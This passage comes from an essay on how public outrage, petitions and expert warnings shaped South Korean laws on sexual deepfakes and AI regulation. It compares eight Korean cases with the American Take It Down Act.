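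Two other studies use only Kingdon's theory. *A Study on Changes in Child Abuse Prevention and Protection Policy* (Park) follows child abuse law from 2014 and finds that the three streams did not fully meet until one child's death in October 2020 aroused public opinion. *An Analysis of the Enactment Process* (권) applies the theory to a framework law on violence against women. It includes the #MeToo movement in the problem stream, and a change of government and pressure from women's organisations in the politics stream.

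Such studies are limited because a scholar can describe almost any law, once it exists, as the result of a problem, a proposal and politics coming together. Park's study is the more useful of the two because it covers years in which these three streams did not come together.

### Which petitions people sign

*Mobilizing grievances in the internet age* (Kim and Suh, 2024) examined the 45,766 petitions on the Blue House site that gathered at least 100 signatures between its opening in 2017 and its closure in 2022. Only 283 of them, or 0.6 per cent, reached 200,000 signatures. Petitions on human rights and gender equality attracted disproportionate support, making up 10.4 per cent of the total but 25.4 per cent of those that reached 200,000. The largest category, public health and welfare, did much worse.

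The most common words in the successful petitions, apart from "year", were "perpetrator", "kid", "victim" and "incident". Kim and Suh used a language model that detects emotions in Korean text and found that petitions expressing guilt or loathing were much more likely to succeed. They conclude that petitioners usually ask the state to act on a single incident rather than reform an institution.

An earlier study, *What happens in the Blue House Online Petition?* (Song and 박, 2019), covered 88,113 petitions, including those with few signatures. Petitions that expressed anger attracted more signatures than those that expressed sadness, and anger was most effective when the subject was part of everyday life. The subjects with the most petitions were not always those with the most signatures.

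These findings apply well to sexual deepfakes but poorly to the rest of AI policy. Sexual deepfakes have a perpetrator, a victim and, since 2024, a setting as ordinary as a school, whereas a petition about labels on generated images or tests for large models would have no perpetrator or victim.

Petitions also affected press coverage. *Online Petitioning and Political Participation* (2020) compared the 51 petitions that the Blue House answered in the site's first year with reports in 54 news outlets. It found that coverage of most subjects rose after the petition passed 200,000 signatures. Petitions based on personal experience tended to raise new subjects, while those that cited news reports spread subjects already in the press. The sample contains only successful petitions, so it cannot show whether unsuccessful ones also attracted reporters.

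### Harsh laws and lenient courts

Korean criminologists often describe their country as a case of penal populism. They cite laws passed since the 2000s on sexual offences against children, which introduced longer sentences, a public register, electronic monitoring and chemical castration. *A Punitive But Non-Punitive Society*, a thesis at Victoria University of Wellington, tests the claim against newspaper articles, social media, bills and the minutes of the National Assembly. It confirms that public anger strongly influenced these laws, but almost only where the victims were children.

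Over the same years the imprisonment rate fell quickly and then stayed level, well below the rates in the United States, England and New Zealand. The thesis attributes the fall mainly to changes in pardons, parole and pretrial detention. It also argues that judges, made more independent by the reforms of the period, could resist the pressure for longer sentences.

The same division between parliament and the courts appears in deepfake cases, where judges suspended nearly half the sentences in Cho's sample. Raising a maximum sentence is easy for politicians if judges seldom impose it. The thesis also gives one reason for the difference between 2021 and 2024, which is that the public was thinking about schoolchildren in 2024.

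Anger over one crime can also change general rules. On 14 October 2018 a man killed an employee at an internet café in Seoul. At the time, courts had to reduce the sentences of offenders with diminished responsibility. A petition prompted an amendment to the Criminal Act, which made the reduction optional on 18 December. The new rule applies to every defendant with a mental disorder. 李 (2020), in *Korean Criminal Law and Jurisprudence*, discusses the change as a conflict between democracy and the rule of law.

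After the Nth Room arrests of March 2020, lawmakers again responded first by proposing heavier punishment. Baek Hye-ryun of the Democratic Party proposed three bills, one of which set a prison term of up to ten years for distributing secretly filmed images, according to Lee and Lee's *"Must Pay Properly"*. A year later, the sentencing commission's guidelines allowed up to 29 years and three months for the worst digital sex crimes, according to Lee's *Awareness and Punishment Have Changed... Yet Blind Spots Remain*.

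A law's chances of passing also depend on whom it targets. *Analyzing the Legislation Process*, a 2018 study by 金 and 郭, starts from the theory that lawmakers treat groups according to how society sees them. Anonymous men in chat rooms have nobody to defend them in committee, while internet companies have trade associations and lawyers.

### Eight Korean cases

The table shows the number of days from the peak of public attention to the final plenary vote. For petitions to the Assembly, the count starts on the day the petition qualified, or on the last day it could have qualified.

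| Case | Public attention | Earlier expert warnings | Ready bill | Organised opponent | Days from peak attention to enactment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake offence, 2020 | High: 100,000 signatures | Yes, from campaigners | Yes, since 2018 | None | 24 | Narrow new offence |
| K-pop deepfake petition, 2021 | High: 390,000 signatures | Yes, from Deeptrace and the bar association | Not known | None | No law | Promise of policing |
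| Iruda chatbot, 2021 | High for some weeks | Not known | Not needed, as the privacy law applied | The company | 106, to a fine | Fine under existing law |
| Election deepfake ban, 2023 | Low | Yes, from the NEC in 2022 | Yes | None | No peak (26 from deadlock to vote) | 90-day ban |
| Deepfake amendment, 2024 | Very high | Yes, from the Justice Ministry's panel | Yes, many | None | 32 | Making and viewing punished |
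| AI textbooks, 2024 to 2025 | Moderate: 56,000 signatures | Yes, from UNESCO | Yes, by December 2024 | Education ministry, publishers | About 400 | Loss of textbook status |
| Labelling duty, 2024 | High for deepfakes, low for labels | Yes | Yes, since June 2024 | Startups, mostly afterwards | 123 | Duty on AI companies |
| Computing threshold, 2024 to 2026 | Almost none | Yes | Foreign model from 2023 | None | No peak | Rule that no model met at first |

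The explanation that visible victims turned public attention into law works best for the contrast between 2021 and 2024, when the demand was much the same but the victims changed from singers to people's classmates. It does not explain the election ban or the computing threshold, where there were no identifiable victims. It also fits the 2020 offence poorly, because people had signed petitions mainly about women whom the Nth Room's operators had blackmailed, while parliament legislated to protect women in faked images.

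Real victims are not enough either, since the Seoul National University case had dozens and led to no law on its own. The number of people who felt at risk probably mattered more than sympathy for those already harmed. *Frame analysis of deepfake digital sex crime* (2025) sorted 330 articles on the 2024 scandal from four national newspapers by their main angle. It classed 24.5 per cent as mostly about remedies and policy and only 4.5 per cent as centred on the victims.

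**Waiting bills.** In every case where parliament acted fast, it already had a bill to work from. That can explain how it was able to act within a month, but not why it acted in that particular month. Members file so many bills that they have usually proposed something on any well-known problem, and these bills can wait for years. The 2018 bill on faked images waited two years, and the first AI bill waited more than four.

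**Easy remedies.** Parliament's preference for easy measures explains well what it included and left out. In autumn 2024 it raised prison terms with no votes against, but asked little of platforms. This preference doesn't explain the timing, because punishing people who watched deepfakes would have been just as easy in 2021. Parliament has also passed harder measures. In May 2020, two months after millions of people had signed petitions, it imposed duties on internet companies over their objections, with penalties that included a 3 per cent surcharge.

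Opposition to those duties grew louder when they took effect. In December 2021 Naver and Kakao began to check the images people posted in open chat rooms, and some users asked whether the filters had deleted even pictures of cats. The law professor Kim revived the charge of censorship in *Internet Regulation Legislation Swayed by Propaganda*. The lawyer Lee Eun-ui, who had called the parties hasty in March 2020, told Asia Economy that parliament had passed the law urgently without examining it from enough angles (*Were Even 'Goyang-i Jjal' Deleted?*). Organised opponents can lose at the height of public anger, but they get a second chance once the law's drawbacks are visible.

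**Foreign precedents and experts.** The election ban, the labelling clause and the computing threshold all had foreign precedents, and they are the three cases in which the public asked for least. Foreign precedents and expert advice explain the response to sexual deepfakes poorly. South Korea went further than most of the countries it could have copied, and the Justice Ministry's own experts had recommended changes in 2022, but parliament took them up only after the scandal. Specialists gave warnings in nearly every case, including the one that produced no law, so expert warnings alone are a poor predictor of legislation.

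Upcoming elections may explain some of what the four accounts do not. The National Assembly created the 2020 offence six weeks before a general election and passed the ban on election deepfakes less than four months before one, but it passed the 2024 amendment at the start of a four-year term.

### Few cases and organised attention

Eight cases are too few to tell four explanations apart, especially when several causes were present together. In 2024, for example, the victims were schoolchildren, the bills were ready, the remedy was cheap and nobody organised against it. Six of the eight cases ended in a new rule, because a history of laws mostly covers outcries that produced one. By August 2022, 46 petitions had qualified on the Assembly's site with few significant results, according to Na and Lee. A fairer sample would include more outcries that did not quickly lead to a law, such as the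 entertainers' campaign against scam advertisements.

The number of days between peak public attention and a new law depends on which date is treated as the peak. The 2020 offence passed 24 days after the petition qualified, but about two weeks before anger over the Nth Room peaked. If the later date is used, the law came before the attention that supposedly produced it. Daily figures for searches and news reports, collected in the same way for every case, would give a better test.

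People also work to create public attention. *How public anger changed South Korean society* (Tsuji, 2023) traces the anger of 2020 to the work of journalists and activists. Journalists and volunteers also brought the Seoul National University case and the 2024 list of schools to public notice. They could do this partly because networks already existed. Bartolozzi and colleagues recall that thousands of women had posted under the hashtag "I am a feminist" in 2015, and later campaigns used the same method.

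This suggests that people partly create such events, rather than the events simply happening to a society. The abuse had gone on for years, and each scandal began when campaigners collected the evidence in a form that others could share. The same campaigners often had demands ready. Their preparation may therefore contribute as much to a law that follows such a scandal as the size of the outcry does, and an equally serious harm without campaigners may never appear in a table like this one.

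Officials can create attention too. The police announced a round of arrests the day before the first Nth Room petition qualified. It is unclear whether the announcement helped the petition reach the threshold.

### The American Take It Down Act

The United States had similar scandals in a different order. In October 2023, boys at schools in Texas and New Jersey used apps to make fake nude pictures of girls they knew. In January 2024, fake sexual images of a famous singer spread on X, where one post had about 47 million views before X removed it. Senators responded with a bill to let victims sue, which the Senate passed in July 2024. The House did not vote on it before the congressional term ended.

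The schoolgirls' cases led to the Take It Down Act. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in June 2024. The Senate passed it in December, too late for the House to act, and again in February 2025. The House approved it by 409 to 2 on 28 April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

In the United States, as in South Korea, the outcry over a celebrity produced no law of its own, while pupils and their parents got a law that passed with almost no votes against. In both countries, it seems to have mattered that the victims resembled voters' own children. But the American law took 11 months from its introduction, compared with 30 days in South Korea, partly because two chambers had to pass it in the same term.

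Companies do not always organise against new platform duties. In the United States, Meta, Google, TikTok and others supported the Take It Down Act despite its 48-hour deadline for removing images. The main objections came from civil liberties groups, which feared that people would use false requests to remove lawful material. Large companies already had systems for removing images, and a single federal rule may have suited them better than many state ones.

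### The case for expert agendas

The strongest reason to let specialists set the agenda is that some harms have no victims yet. Nobody could petition on behalf of people whom a future AI model might injure, and once there are victims, it may be too late to prevent the harm. Sexual deepfakes pose the same problem on a smaller scale, because even if a court punishes the person who made an image, nobody can be sure that every copy has been deleted.

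Specialists also notice useful measures that an angry public overlooks. The Justice Ministry's panel had asked for rules on preserving digital evidence, which protesters never demanded. Public pressure can also turn against people with few defenders. When about 500 asylum seekers from Yemen reached Jeju island in 2018, Blue House petitions against them influenced the direction of refugee policy, according to the case study *How did e-petition systems influence the dynamics of agenda-setting?*

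However, experts can misjudge which danger is most serious, or pick the right one for the wrong reason. In 2020, researchers at University College London ranked faked audio and video as the most dangerous AI crime of the following 15 years. According to Bartolozzi and colleagues, the researchers stressed that people believe what they see and hear. This argument leaves out the harm a sexual deepfake can do even when nobody believes it is real. Bartolozzi and colleagues also cite Jola Gockel, who argues that political deepfakes have received more scrutiny than pornographic ones.

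### The case for public agendas

The people most exposed to sexual deepfakes understood the problem earlier than most officials did. Schwartz interviewed 50 feminist activists and others in South Korea in 2018 and 2019. Many described digital sex crimes as an urgent legal problem, and one wanted a right to have images deleted and protection for victims who went to the police. In March 2020, a senior court administrator admitted to the committee writing the first deepfake offence that he did not know much about the subject. Over the six years after the interviews, parliament and the government adopted much of what the interviewees had called for.

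Public agendas also have a claim to legitimacy. Kim Byeong-rok, a law professor at Chosun University whom Lee quotes, argues that the Blue House site made up for weaknesses in representative democracy, because anyone could use it and the government had to answer popular petitions. Expert panels lack this claim, since their members are often unknown to the people their proposals affect, and companies can have more influence over a technical committee than over the public.

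The number of signatures on an online petition is a poor measure of what the public wants. Kim and Suh warn that younger, richer and better-educated people are more likely to start and sign online petitions. The Blue House petition site kept no information on who its users were, so nobody can check how well they represented the country.

Legitimacy also depends on whether the public can judge the result. Voters could see whether parliament had voted to punish people who watched deepfakes, but they would find it much harder to tell whether 10²⁶ calculations was the right threshold and would have to rely on specialists to explain the choice.

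Kingdon's distinction suggests that the public can raise a subject while specialists work out the options. South Korea had both in 2021 and 2022, when hundreds of thousands of people petitioned for action on deepfakes and a ministry panel was drafting detailed reforms. But the petition closed five months before the panel's larger task force opened, and the ministry removed the task force's head before the next scandal.
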